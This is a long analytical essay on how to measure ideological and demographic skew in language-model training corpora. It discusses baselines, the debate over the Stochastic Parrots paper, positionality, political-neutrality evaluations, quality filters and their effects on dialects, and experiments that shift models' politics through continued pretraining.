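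Changing the baseline doesn't always change the answer. In the surveys that Bender and colleagues cite, women and girls were 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. They are about half the population, so R lies between 0.18 and 0.30. The surveys are several years old. Using adults or internet users as the baseline would barely change R, because women are close to half of those groups too. Wikipedia does well only against something like the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, where about 35 of some 1,500 contributors were women. Women's share of Wikipedia's editors is roughly four to six times that. But few people would defend that baseline, and if a skew appears on every baseline people would defend, the choice of baseline doesn't explain it.

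A country can have a high R even when a dataset covers little about it. Zahra and colleagues audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 for testing models. Colombia is the subject of 128 of them, or about 3%, although Colombians are only about 0.65% of the world's population, so its R is more than 4. But 117 of the 128 questions ask when a municipality was founded, and the researchers trace these to a single contributor.

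### What to compare opinions with

None of these ratios measures a worldview, because the English part of the web contains both Margaret Thatcher's speeches and translations of Gramsci. Showing that a viewpoint is overrepresented requires counting opinions in the corpus and comparing the count with a baseline of opinions, and there are at least five candidates for that baseline.

In the invented corpus, 70% of the passages about poverty blame poor people's choices. The most obvious baseline is what living people think. If a poll found that 35% of people blame poor people's choices, R would be 2, which would support the critics' claim of a skew. Pollsters would still have to decide whom to ask. Polling only Americans would be odd for an English corpus that Indians and Nigerians also helped to write, so another option is to poll everyone who speaks the language of the corpus. This could change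 R a lot, because answers to Pew's questions about inequality vary so much between countries.

A third candidate baseline is everything people have written. R would then be close to 1 for any corpus that samples the written record fairly, however lopsided that record is. The critical theorists object to the record itself, so this baseline can't detect the problem they describe.

Opinion polls are nearly as awkward for the critics, because in the earlier village example, the written record matched public opinion exactly once everyone sincerely approved of the landlord.

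A critic who thinks that people sincerely agree with the dominant view needs a baseline that their agreement doesn't affect, such as informed opinion. In the earlier example, social scientists blamed poor people's choices in only 10% of their passages, which would make R equal to 7. But someone has to decide who is informed, and Gramsci would have asked whether the social scientists' views are influenced by whoever pays them.

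The last candidate is what people would say in a just society, where nobody depended on a landlord's goodwill or lacked the time to write. No one can poll such a society, and people who agree on how to imagine it can still disagree about the result. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier asked much the same question but reached a different answer, as Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity*. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and picks whatever gives the highest average welfare, while Rawls's chooser makes sure that the worst-off do as well as possible.

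Suppose that one rent policy leaves landlords with a welfare of 10 and tenants with 2, while another leaves landlords with 5 and tenants with 4. With equal numbers of each, the averages are 6 and 4.5, so Harsanyi would pick the first policy. Rawls would pick the second, because the worse-off group, the tenants, has 4 instead of 2. A corpus full of arguments for the first policy would look skewed to Rawls and reasonable to Harsanyi.

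### Data as it is

Besides objecting that size is not the problem, Goldberg complained that Bender and colleagues made a political argument in the Stochastic Parrots paper without admitting it. He distinguished a model that reflects "the data as it is" from one that reflects "the world as we believe it should be". In his view, they had chosen the second without mentioning that there was a choice, and the beliefs they had in mind were North American and left-leaning, while other groups have different beliefs about how the world should be.

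Goldberg's case for the first option is mostly practical. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, so it will let abusive posts through when a company uses it to moderate a forum. Historians who study a society through its texts need a model that retains the prejudices in those texts. Novelists may want help writing bigoted characters. Goldberg thought that developers should usually deal with unwanted language in the application, case by case, and that there might be room for two kinds of model.

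A day later he added that the paper could be read more mildly, as a list of risks for a careful developer to consider rather than a prescription for how every model should behave. On that reading, his complaint that the paper is one-sided no longer applies, and the rest of what he wrote about its politics is easy to reconcile with it. At least two readers who commented on his essay thought this reading was right, and the paper's wording supports them, since much of it describes what could follow *if* a model produced certain text.

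One of those readers also made a better objection. The reader agreed with Goldberg that a model of language use should reflect how people actually use language but, following Bender, doubted that web text is a natural sample of that use. People chose which sites to crawl and how to filter the text. C4 could be called "the data as it is" whether its forbidden words were removed or left in. A historian of one newspaper knows exactly which data her model should reflect, but for a chatbot that answers questions about everything, "the data as it is" means whatever the developers happened to collect, which is as much a choice of baseline as any that Bender and colleagues made.

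Michael Lissack, then at Tongji University in Shanghai, was much harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). His title uses a Dutch word that academics had last widely applied to Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data. The comparison is unfair, as nobody has accused Bender and colleagues of inventing anything. Lissack says they should have labelled their paper as advocacy, stated its presuppositions, and weighed the benefits of language models against the harms.

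His second demand is reasonable for the word "hegemonic", which the paper never defines. But the paper does name the general population as its baseline for opinions in US and UK English. The demand about benefits concerns a different question, because a corpus could be skewed even if the models trained on it did a great deal of good.

Another reader of Goldberg's essay replied that researchers who assumed bigger models are better never had to label that view as one-sided. The reader argued that asking only the dissenters to label theirs makes them look less trustworthy and so protects the dominant outlook. This is a fair point about who has to explain themselves, but it doesn't excuse anyone from stating a baseline, because both sides could be asked to do it.

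### Comparing corpora without a neutral one

Mapmakers face a similar problem. No flat map can show the whole globe without distortion, but some maps are still better than others. On the Mercator projection, the familiar map with straight lines of latitude and longitude, Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is really about fourteen times larger. An equal-area map gets their relative sizes right, so we can say that Mercator distorts area more without having a perfect map.

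A sceptic can answer that mapmakers have a globe to check against, and that opinions have no globe. But some comparisons between corpora don't need one. If two corpora have shares $c_1$ and $c_2$ of something, and $b$ is its share of the baseline, then

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \frac{c_1/b}{c_2/b} = \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

and the baseline cancels. Wilson and colleagues also examined the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models, and found that English made up 57% of them by volume. English therefore has about 1.4 times the share there that it has in Common Crawl, whichever baseline one prefers. (The two figures count different things, bytes and pages, so this is approximate.)

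Having more English isn't the same as being more skewed. If $c_1$ is the larger share, the first corpus is further from the baseline than the second when

$$b < \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}$$

The halfway point between Hugging Face and Common Crawl is 49.5%. Hugging Face is the more skewed of the two on the first four baselines in the table. W3Techs' figure is also 49.5%, so on that baseline the two are equally far off, in opposite directions.

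The same reasoning works for opinions. If 70% of the relevant passages in one corpus blame poor people's choices and 60% do in another, people can agree that the first is more skewed without agreeing on a baseline, as long as they all put the baseline below 65%. Someone who sets it at 10%, based on informed opinion, and someone who sets it at 50%, based on a poll, would both call the first corpus more skewed. This greatly weakens the claim that a skew can't be measured.

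Some corpora can't be ranked as better or worse overall. One may be worse than another in how it depicts poverty but better in how it depicts women doctors, and a critic then has to decide which matters more. Map projections involve a similar tradeoff. Sailors kept using Mercator because it preserves angles, which they needed for steering a course, even though it greatly exaggerates the size of Greenland.

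Claims of exclusion depend even less on the choice of baseline. If a group's share of a corpus is zero, R is zero on every baseline that includes the group. The spoken Māori that Te Hiku Media had on tape was missing from the web by any standard. When a filter causes the loss, researchers can also use the developers' own unfiltered crawl as the baseline. They can then show that C4's word list removed pages by gay writers at a higher rate than other pages, without deciding how many such pages a corpus should have.

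Such a comparison can't establish that the removal was wrong. The same filter removes spam, and nobody objects to the fall in spammers' share. Neuman writes that "every allegation of bias ultimately invokes some conception of justice", and he cites Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who in 2020 criticized many papers on bias for reporting differences between groups without stating whom they harmed or why that was unjust. A claim of harm needs a rule about how to treat people, but it often doesn't need a distribution to compare against. If a moderation program deletes a harmless post in Burmese, the deletion wrongs the person who wrote it. The proportion of Burmese in the training data explains the error, but the deletion would be an error whatever that proportion was.

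The charge of hegemony is harder to treat in this way. A tenant who reads that poor people are poor because of their choices hasn't had anything deleted. To call this a harm, a critic has to argue that the explanation is false or misleading, or that the tenant would have rejected it if she had seen others. Goldberg is right that these arguments are political, but that doesn't make them arbitrary, since economists and sociologists have evidence about why people are poor.

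### The view from nowhere

Other writers think it was a mistake to ask for a neutral corpus at all. Their main source is Donna Haraway, an American historian of science, who attacked the idea of a detached observer in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), calling it the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Pictures from satellites and medical scanners, for example, look like plain views of the world, although people designed the instruments and chose where to point them. She thought people come closer to objectivity by admitting where they stand, because others can then ask what they cannot see from there.

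Haraway denied that all views are equally biased, though she is sometimes read as saying so. "Relativism is a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", she wrote, and she regarded it as the same trick as claiming a neutral view. She also warned against assuming that oppressed people see things correctly just because they are oppressed. Her argument therefore doesn't support a developer who says that any corpus will do because all of them have a slant.

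Murray-Rust and colleagues apply her argument to language models. They write that developers present their models as even-handed tools with no position of their own, only some bias that engineers can reduce. To talk of reducing bias is to assume that a model could have none. They take an example from earlier work on websites that require real names. One can ask whether such a policy is biased, and many of the drag performers and Native Americans whose accounts Facebook suspended in 2014 would have said it was. But that question leaves out what a real name is, who decides, and whether the site needs the rule. Anyone who answers it takes a position on these matters, so making the software more accurate wouldn't make it neutral.

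They would therefore ask of a model "where is this spoken from?" and describe its positionality, which builds up in layers from the corpus, the post-training, the system prompt, the application and the conversation. At each layer, they distinguish the makers' position, the behaviour the makers intended and the behaviour that resulted. They give the example of C4, whose makers wanted to remove harmful text but whose filter also removed text in African American English. They also observe that published statements about the people behind a model tend to cover those with little power, such as the workers who rate answers, while the companies describe their own values in general terms.

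Comparing models' positions with one another does not require a neutral corpus. Buyl and colleagues did not need to know which model, if any, described politicians fairly to find that models from different countries described them differently.

If no corpus is neutral, having a position is not in itself a fault. A trade-union newsletter has one, and so does a white supremacist forum. Someone who objects to the forum needs a further reason, which the vocabulary of positionality doesn't supply. A company could also publish a frank account of its position without changing anything about its model. Murray-Rust and colleagues would reply that people could then contest the position openly, which they can't do while the company denies having one.

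They raise two further objections to their own argument. The first is that feminist scholars, many of them Black women, developed the idea of positionality to explain why society gives people like them too little credit, so applying it to a corporation's software may seem perverse. They reply that people give models too much credit rather than too little. The second is that a model hasn't lived anywhere and can't be held accountable for what it says. They accept this, but argue that people treat a chatbot as a speaker anyway, so it is useful to ask what sort of speaker people take it for.

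If every corpus has a position, critics can't show that a corpus is hegemonic just by showing that it has one. They would have to show that people mistake its position for neutrality, as a reader does who notices the politics of a socialist newspaper but not those of the business pages. Counting documents won't test this, because it is a claim about readers. Researchers could show people the same answer about rents twice, attributed once to a named landlords' association and once to a chatbot, and see whether they notice its slant more quickly in the first case.

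### The view from everywhere

Neuman draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. Rawls wanted people to reason about justice behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know their class, race or sex. His critics replied that nobody can forget these things. A rich man behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A language model has no class or sex to forget, and it has learned from the writing of rich and poor, colonisers and colonised. Neuman therefore suggests that it might reach impartiality by combining identities rather than removing them, as Rawls tried to do. He calls the result a "view from everywhere".

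He offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that it could fail, since a model might only average the opinions in its corpus or repeat the language of rights and inclusion that its post-training rewarded. He says that calling such output unbiased would make one historical morality the standard for judging all others. Murray-Rust and colleagues say something close to this, though they cite him as an opponent. They reply that the supposed everywhere is really "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address", because it comes from a particular crawl, raters and instructions.

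A simpler difficulty is that adding views together requires weights, and the weights are a baseline. In the earlier example of an imaginary village of 100 people, 20 think that the landlord deserves his wealth. If everyone now writes honestly, but each of the 20 writes six times as much as each of the others, the 20 produce 120 pages for every 80 from the rest, or 60% of the village's text. The text includes everyone's view, but a model that averages it will still estimate support for the landlord at 60%, while an average of the villagers would give 20%. To get 20% from the text, someone has to know who wrote what and decide that each person should count once.

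Neuman would ask, among other things, whether a model's judgements stay the same when the demographic labels in a case are swapped but the material circumstances are not. If a model recommends evicting Ahmed but gives Adam another month in the same circumstances, it is treating them unfairly, and a researcher can easily discover this without any baseline except equal treatment. But a model that recommends evicting both would pass. Anatole France made a similar point in 1894, when he ironically praised the majestic equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Neuman knows that identical treatment can preserve unequal starting points, and he also wants the principles behind a model's decisions to remain defensible when the identities, interests and relative numbers of the affected groups change. He asks, too, whether a model improves the position of the least advantaged,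 but that is Rawls's principle, and Harsanyi wouldn't have accepted it as a test of impartiality.

### Approximate neutrality

Some researchers accept that full neutrality is impossible but try to approximate it. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued for this approach in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree. They describe techniques for single answers, whole systems and the market as a whole. In a single answer, for example, a model can decline to take sides or set out several reasonable views, while across the market people could choose among models with different leanings.

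Each technique brings its own baseline. A chatbot that sets out the reasonable views needs a list of them, and whoever writes the list decides whether it includes abolishing private landlords. In a market of models, the baseline is the range of outlooks that people are willing to pay to train. Large models are expensive to train, so that range may not include the outlooks of many tenants' unions.

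The developers' own tests are more concrete. In October 2025 OpenAI described an evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The baseline is an objective answer as OpenAI defines it, which shouldn't change when a question is worded in a more partisan way.

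Anthropic published *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* the following month. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite sides of American politics, for instance to argue for the Democrats' approach to health care and for the Republicans'. Another model judged whether both requests had received equally good help. The baseline here is symmetry, meaning that both sides should get equally good help regardless of how many people support them or how good their arguments are. That rule is defensible for a product that people of both parties use, and it means Anthropic doesn't have to decide who is right about health care. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about such tests, now that governments have begun to demand neutral models.

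Good results on these tests may not carry over to other settings. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit by Bućan and colleagues in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to political-compass questions. A model that is fair to both parties when someone asks for an essay could lean one way once a company tells it to act as a letting agent.

A symmetrical test also can't detect anything both sides have in common. Suppose one party wants to cap rents, the other wants to build more homes, and both take it for granted that some people own the buildings in which others live. A model that writes equally good essays for each party will score perfectly even if it never mentions that tenants could own the buildings. Gramsci's common sense consists largely of what opponents agree on without noticing, so a critic who follows him would expect a thoroughly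 hegemonic model to do well on this kind of test. Anthropic has released its method, so outsiders could add a third request to each pair, for a position that neither party holds, and check whether the model argues for it as well as for the other two.

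## Whether selecting edited text selects dominant views or considered ones

Developers who filter web text for quality have mostly used edited text, such as encyclopedias, books and newspapers, as their standard of good writing. Critics argue that this adds to the advantages the dominant viewpoint already gets from internet access, harassment and crawling. A defender of the filters can reply that editing removes mistakes and outbursts, so what remains is closer to what people believe once they have thought about it.

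### How a filter learns what quality is

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps for selecting web pages. The developer starts with a reference set, a fairly small collection of trusted text. The developer turns the reference documents and a sample of web pages into lists of numbers, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong to the reference set. The developer keeps only the highest-scoring pages, perhaps the top tenth.

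With equal numbers of reference and web documents to learn from, a perfect classifier would give a document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities are how common such documents are in the reference set and on the web. Suppose that articles about treaties make up 4% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while biographies of footballers make up 10% of both. Treaties score 0.8 and footballers 0.5, although the reference set has more footballers. A page therefore gains from being unlike the rest of the web as well as from resembling the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually improved small models' answers to school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the reference text. They suggest that the scores mostly capture similarity of style or subject.

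Google's PaLM used Wikipedia and books for its reference set, much as GPT-3 had. The reference set for DCLM, an open corpus from 2024, combines instruction data written largely by GPT-4 with posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so not every later reference set is edited text.

Many recent filters ask a language model to judge educational value. For the corpus FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 rated a sample of pages on a scale from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learned to reproduce its ratings with less computation. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping only pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, while a cut-off of 2 leaves 36%. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that scored how suitable pages were for schoolchildren, with a cut-off that tightened during training from the top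 half of pages to the top 35%. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports choosing reference texts partly by a language model's ratings and partly by whether the texts improved a model trained on them. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports abandoning ratings of "text quality" because the term was too ambiguous to apply consistently, and scoring educational, scientific and toxic content separately instead.

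These filters give the critics a new reason for concern, because if Llama 3 learned a hegemonic idea of what is educational from its training text, that idea has now influenced which text later models are trained on.

### Editing as reflection

Wikipedia's editors can ask for a source and delete a claim that has none. A newspaper prints corrections and can be sued for libel, and an academic has to satisfy reviewers who may disagree with her. These checks give writers a reason to reconsider what they first wrote, which someone posting a casual comment online may not have.

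Selecting edited text might favor what Rawls called "considered judgments". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he tested principles against these judgments, which exclude those people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Editing is fairly good at removing judgments made in distress or fear, but much less good at removing self-interested ones. A landlords' association can pay for a calm, well-sourced article against rent caps, while a tenant who has just received an eviction notice will probably write something angrier. An editor who cuts for tone will keep the association's article and remove what the tenant wrote.

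There is some evidence that revision moderates political slant. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared articles on American politics in Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by counting phrases that one party uses more than the other. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more biased overall, but the difference in bias between the two encyclopaedias' articles on a topic was smaller when the Wikipedia article had been revised more. This is what the defence predicts, although a count of partisan phrases can't detect an assumption that both parties share.

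In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. They found that 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera's. Zuckerman's example of the bad driver draws on this comparison, which was between the articles themselves, not between models trained on them. Both outlets have editors, and both had smaller gaps than the corpus as a whole. But their gaps also differed from each other, so it matters which edited outlets a developer selects.

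### Editing as a gate

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu would have asked whose writing editors accept. He called the way of speaking that schools and the state treat as correct "legitimate language". *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that such legitimacy is a form of capital that serves the material interests of dominant groups. In *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), Bourdieu gives the example of a mayor of Pau, in south-west France, who addressed a crowd in the local Béarnais, which a newspaper praised as a thoughtful gesture. Nobody would have praised a farmer for speaking Béarnais, because people admired the mayor's choice only because they knew he could have spoken French.

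*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to chatbots. Standard language ideology is the belief that some varieties of a language, usually those of more prestigious groups, are better than others. Linguists reject this belief because non-standard varieties, such as African American English, have consistent grammars of their own. Smith and colleagues argue that choices about which text to collect and filter teach models what to treat as normal. They cite a study in which ChatGPT answered messages in eight non-standard varieties of English. Its answers had over 84% fewer of the variety's features than the messages did, and over 96% fewer for some varieties, including Scottish and Jamaican English. Post-training could have caused much of this reduction, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

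Smith and colleagues also cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. Gramsci might have seen this preference as consent to hegemony, but the speakers may just have disliked a machine's poor imitation of them.

Access to edited publications is also unequal. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that racial minorities were 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. It also examines an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used as a reference, in which 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

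The points above concern who writes and how. To show that edited text favors a dominant viewpoint, the critic also has to show that the accepted form changes what people can say. Suppose a tenant writes that landlords are robbing her street, and an editor changes this to "rents have risen faster than wages". The new sentence is easier to check, so a defender will call it more considered. But it also drops her claim that somebody is to blame, which a critic will call the part that mattered.

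### Style and subject

The defence also holds only if filters detect careful work, not just text that looks careful. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose slightly more. The rewriting raised 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) above FineWeb-Edu's cut-off.

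Some of those pages may have become clearer and deserved a better score. Most were still rejected, so the classifier responds to more than style. But the ratings it learned from look too high. People who scored 100 pages by the same criteria gave marks averaging 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

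The older test by Gururangan and colleagues is stronger evidence against the defence. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and compared its scores with human standards of quality. In a sample of over 17,000 news articles, those from sites that fact-checkers considered unreliable scored about as well as those from reliable sites. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays on whether to travel in a group scored low, perhaps because people wrote about their own holidays. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

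A filter that can't tell reliable news from unreliable news is not selecting for fact-checking, one of the main things editing is supposed to add. FineWeb-Edu's filter might do better, since a language model that rates text for educational value could detect some falsehoods. Running the same news articles through it would show whether it does.

### Whose text the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues also asked whose writing the GPT-3 filter favoured. They collected 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to data on their areas. Using 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average quality score varied with each factor, holding the others fixed. Doubling local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with a degree or a 14-point fall in the percentage of people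 living in rural areas.

Each effect is small, but together the estimates imply a gap of $6.9 + 2.7 + 2.0$, or about 12 points, between a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and one in a fully rural county where 15% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Subject makes a larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The factors in the main analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and some of their apparent effect could come from differences in what the students wrote about. These were all school newspapers, and teachers were probably involved in many of them, so the gap isn't simply one between edited and unedited writing.

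Dodge and colleagues had studied a cruder tool, C4's list of forbidden words, a year earlier. Using a program that guesses dialect from vocabulary, they estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. Of the pages that mention an identity, the list was most likely to remove those that mention a sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither sexual nor offensive. The list therefore removed many ordinary pages, though most of the removed pages in these two groups were the kind its makers wanted to exclude. The researchers counted pages that mention gay people, but the writers of those pages may not be gay.

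The dialect figures are less reliable than they appear. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same program and had three native speakers of African American English check its results in C4. The speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the program rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated over 90% likely. Many of the misclassified documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore partly measures how often pages about rap were removed.

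Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave lower average scores to text labelled as African American English than to text labelled as white mainstream English. This comparison used documents whose labels had a probability of at least 80%, the range where the labels had been least accurate in C4, so it has the same problem. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, which suggests that an edited standard need not count against the dialect. However, text labelled as African American English made up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of its educationally filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth of the share. An educational filter would drop lists of rappers' names however it treated dialect, so it is unclear how much of that fall affected people's actual speech.

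Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used website owners' descriptions of themselves rather than guessing who they were. They took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' jobs, interests and countries, and ran ten filters on other pages from the same sites. Subject matter again had some of the strongest effects on filtering. A replica of GPT-3's filter placed 33% of home inspectors' pages in the lowest-scoring tenth, and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the highest-scoring tenth. People in less prestigious occupations lost slightly more of their pages, but a country's GDP made no significant difference.

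Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better than individuals because they can afford editors, but organisations did worse with every filter. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because many business pages are short and repetitive. Estate agents lost 24% of their pages when the GPT-3 replica removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. This gives little support to the idea that filters favour property owners, although property listings don't express much of a viewpoint.

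### From style and speaker to viewpoint

None of these tests shows which opinions a filter keeps. A filter can change the mix of opinions without responding to opinion at all, provided that people who write in different styles also tend to think differently. Let $e$ be the share of passages in an edited style, $a_E$ and $a_U$ the shares of edited and unedited passages that blame poor people's choices for poverty, and $k_E$ and $k_U$ the fractions of each that the filter keeps. Afterwards, the share that blames poor people's choices is

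$$A' = \frac{e\,k_E\,a_E + (1-e)\,k_U\,a_U}{e\,k_E + (1-e)\,k_U}$$

Suppose that half the passages are edited, and a filter keeps 60% of the edited passages and 10% of the rest. If 90% of edited and 50% of unedited passages blame poverty on poor people's choices, the filter raises the overall share that do so from 70% to about 84%. If those two percentages are swapped, the filter lowers the share to about 56%. If they are equal, the share stays the same. Evidence about dialect or home values can't show which of these happened, because it doesn't measure how often edited and unedited passages express this view.

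Ceron and colleagues come closest to measuring viewpoints. They conclude that filtering and curation have only a limited effect on the political content of corpora, because the pretraining corpora they compared are so similar. This is evidence against a large shift between left and right. But they compared corpora that had already been filtered, rather than a single crawl before and after filtering. A filter could also remove the less common positions on both sides without changing the balance between left and right.

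A few of the labels in Lucy and colleagues' results suggest an outlook, and the results for these labels don't consistently favour one outlook. Self-described atheists were among the people least affected by one set of quality rules. A program for recognising English gave some of its highest scores to pages by Christians and missionaries.

Researchers could test this directly by collecting raw web pages about rent, labeling the position each one takes, and running them through a current filter. They could then rewrite every page in the same style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did, and score them again. If pages that defend landlords still passed more often, the filter would be responding to more than style.

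None of these studies measured what people believe on reflection, so the defence needs a separate test. The political scientist James Fishkin has run "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issue with one another and answer again. If their opinions moved towards those in edited text, that would support the defence. A critic could object that the people who write the briefings are also editors and may favour the same dominant views.

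### The loudest unedited voices

Dropping the filter wouldn't give everyone an equal say. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults. On average, each of them wrote 36 times as many tweets as each of the others. A newspaper editor would not print readers' letters in that proportion. Edited text also has prolific writers. Gururangan and colleagues note that relatively few people wrote most of Wikipedia, but other editors can cut what they write.

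A filter can delete harassment from a corpus, but it can't add the posts that the targets decided not to write because of it. It may also delete some of the targets' own posts because, as Smith and colleagues note, programs that detect hate speech wrongly flag Black users' tweets more often. People also use forums and comment sections to complain about a boss or landlord they flatter in public, and a filter that favours newspaper style will probably discard many of those complaints.

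Developers could keep this text but limit how much any one account contributes, which would reduce the influence of prolific posters without penalising anyone's dialect. This is fairly easy on a forum where every post carries a username, but much harder in a general web crawl, which seldom records who wrote a page.

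## What happens to a model's viewpoint when its training text is changed

Comparing a model with its corpus can show that they share a viewpoint, but not that the corpus caused the model's viewpoint. A more direct test is to train two copies of a model on different text, keep everything else the same, and ask both the same questions. If their answers differ more than those of two copies trained on the same text, the change in text caused the extra difference.

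Hardly anyone can test the effect of changing the training text at full scale, because pretraining a leading model costs too much to repeat for an experiment, and the companies that could afford it have little commercial reason to find out. It is also hard to change web text in only one respect. A researcher who deletes every passage that blames poor people for their poverty will also delete many newspaper columns, and the model may then differ because it has seen fewer columns.

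*LECAT* (2026) avoids both problems by training a very small model, with 68 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from scratch on simple stories. The researchers added sentences about invented groups, including some that linked people called "valins" with poverty. The web contains no established views about valins, so whatever the model learns about them must come from those sentences. But a model trained only on simple stories has no existing viewpoint on rent that new text could change.

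Most researchers save money by taking an existing model and continuing its pretraining on text they have chosen. This shows what the new text adds to what the model had already learned, but not what the model would have been like if it had learned from different text from the start.

In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared two finished models rather than training models on different text, although they describe their subject as cross-corpus training. They asked GPT-4 and a Chinese model 200 questions about individualism and hierarchy, such as whether an employee should pursue a groundbreaking project or help the team meet a deadline. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and the Chinese model scored −0.89. For acceptance of hierarchy, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and the Chinese model scored 0.76.

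The researchers conclude that models reflect the culture of their training text. But different companies made these two models, under different laws and with different post-training, and neither company has published its training text. The researchers identify the Chinese model as ERNIE Bot in the abstract, but in the methods section they describe it only as a leading model, "e.g." ERNIE Bot or Tongyi Qianwen. They also asked each question only once. Buyl and colleagues, who found similar differences between regions, point out that a model's region affects its training text, languages and moderation policies all at once.

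### Partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, asked whether text that isn't openly hateful can still bias a model. They built six corpora of about the same size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and the same three kinds from Reddit, and filtered out hateful posts to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and gave the resulting models the Political Compass test, whose social and economic scales run from −10 to 10.

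Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news, but news had the larger effect on its economic score (0.90 compared with 0.61). Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because people on forums argue more about culture wars, while newspapers report more on the economy. Training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for longer did not push it to either extreme.

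Later work casts doubt on the test they used. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, further trained four newer models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. Their results allow 32 comparisons for each kind of text, one for each combination of model, task and scale. Neutral text changed the score significantly in 26 comparisons and political text in 24. A model's score can therefore change after partisan training for reasons unrelated to the partisanship.

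An experiment needs a control for this reason. Let $m_0$ be a model's score at the start, $m_P$ its score after partisan text, and $m_N$ its score after the same amount of neutral text. The part of the change that the partisanship explains is

$$(m_P - m_0) - (m_N - m_0) = m_P - m_N$$

so the two trained copies should be compared with each other, not with the original. Feng's result partly survives this objection. Kamal and colleagues counted how often scores moved, not which way they went, and a disturbance that any text would cause has no reason to match the politics of the text. But the famous six-point swing is a before-and-after figure, so some of it may be disturbance.

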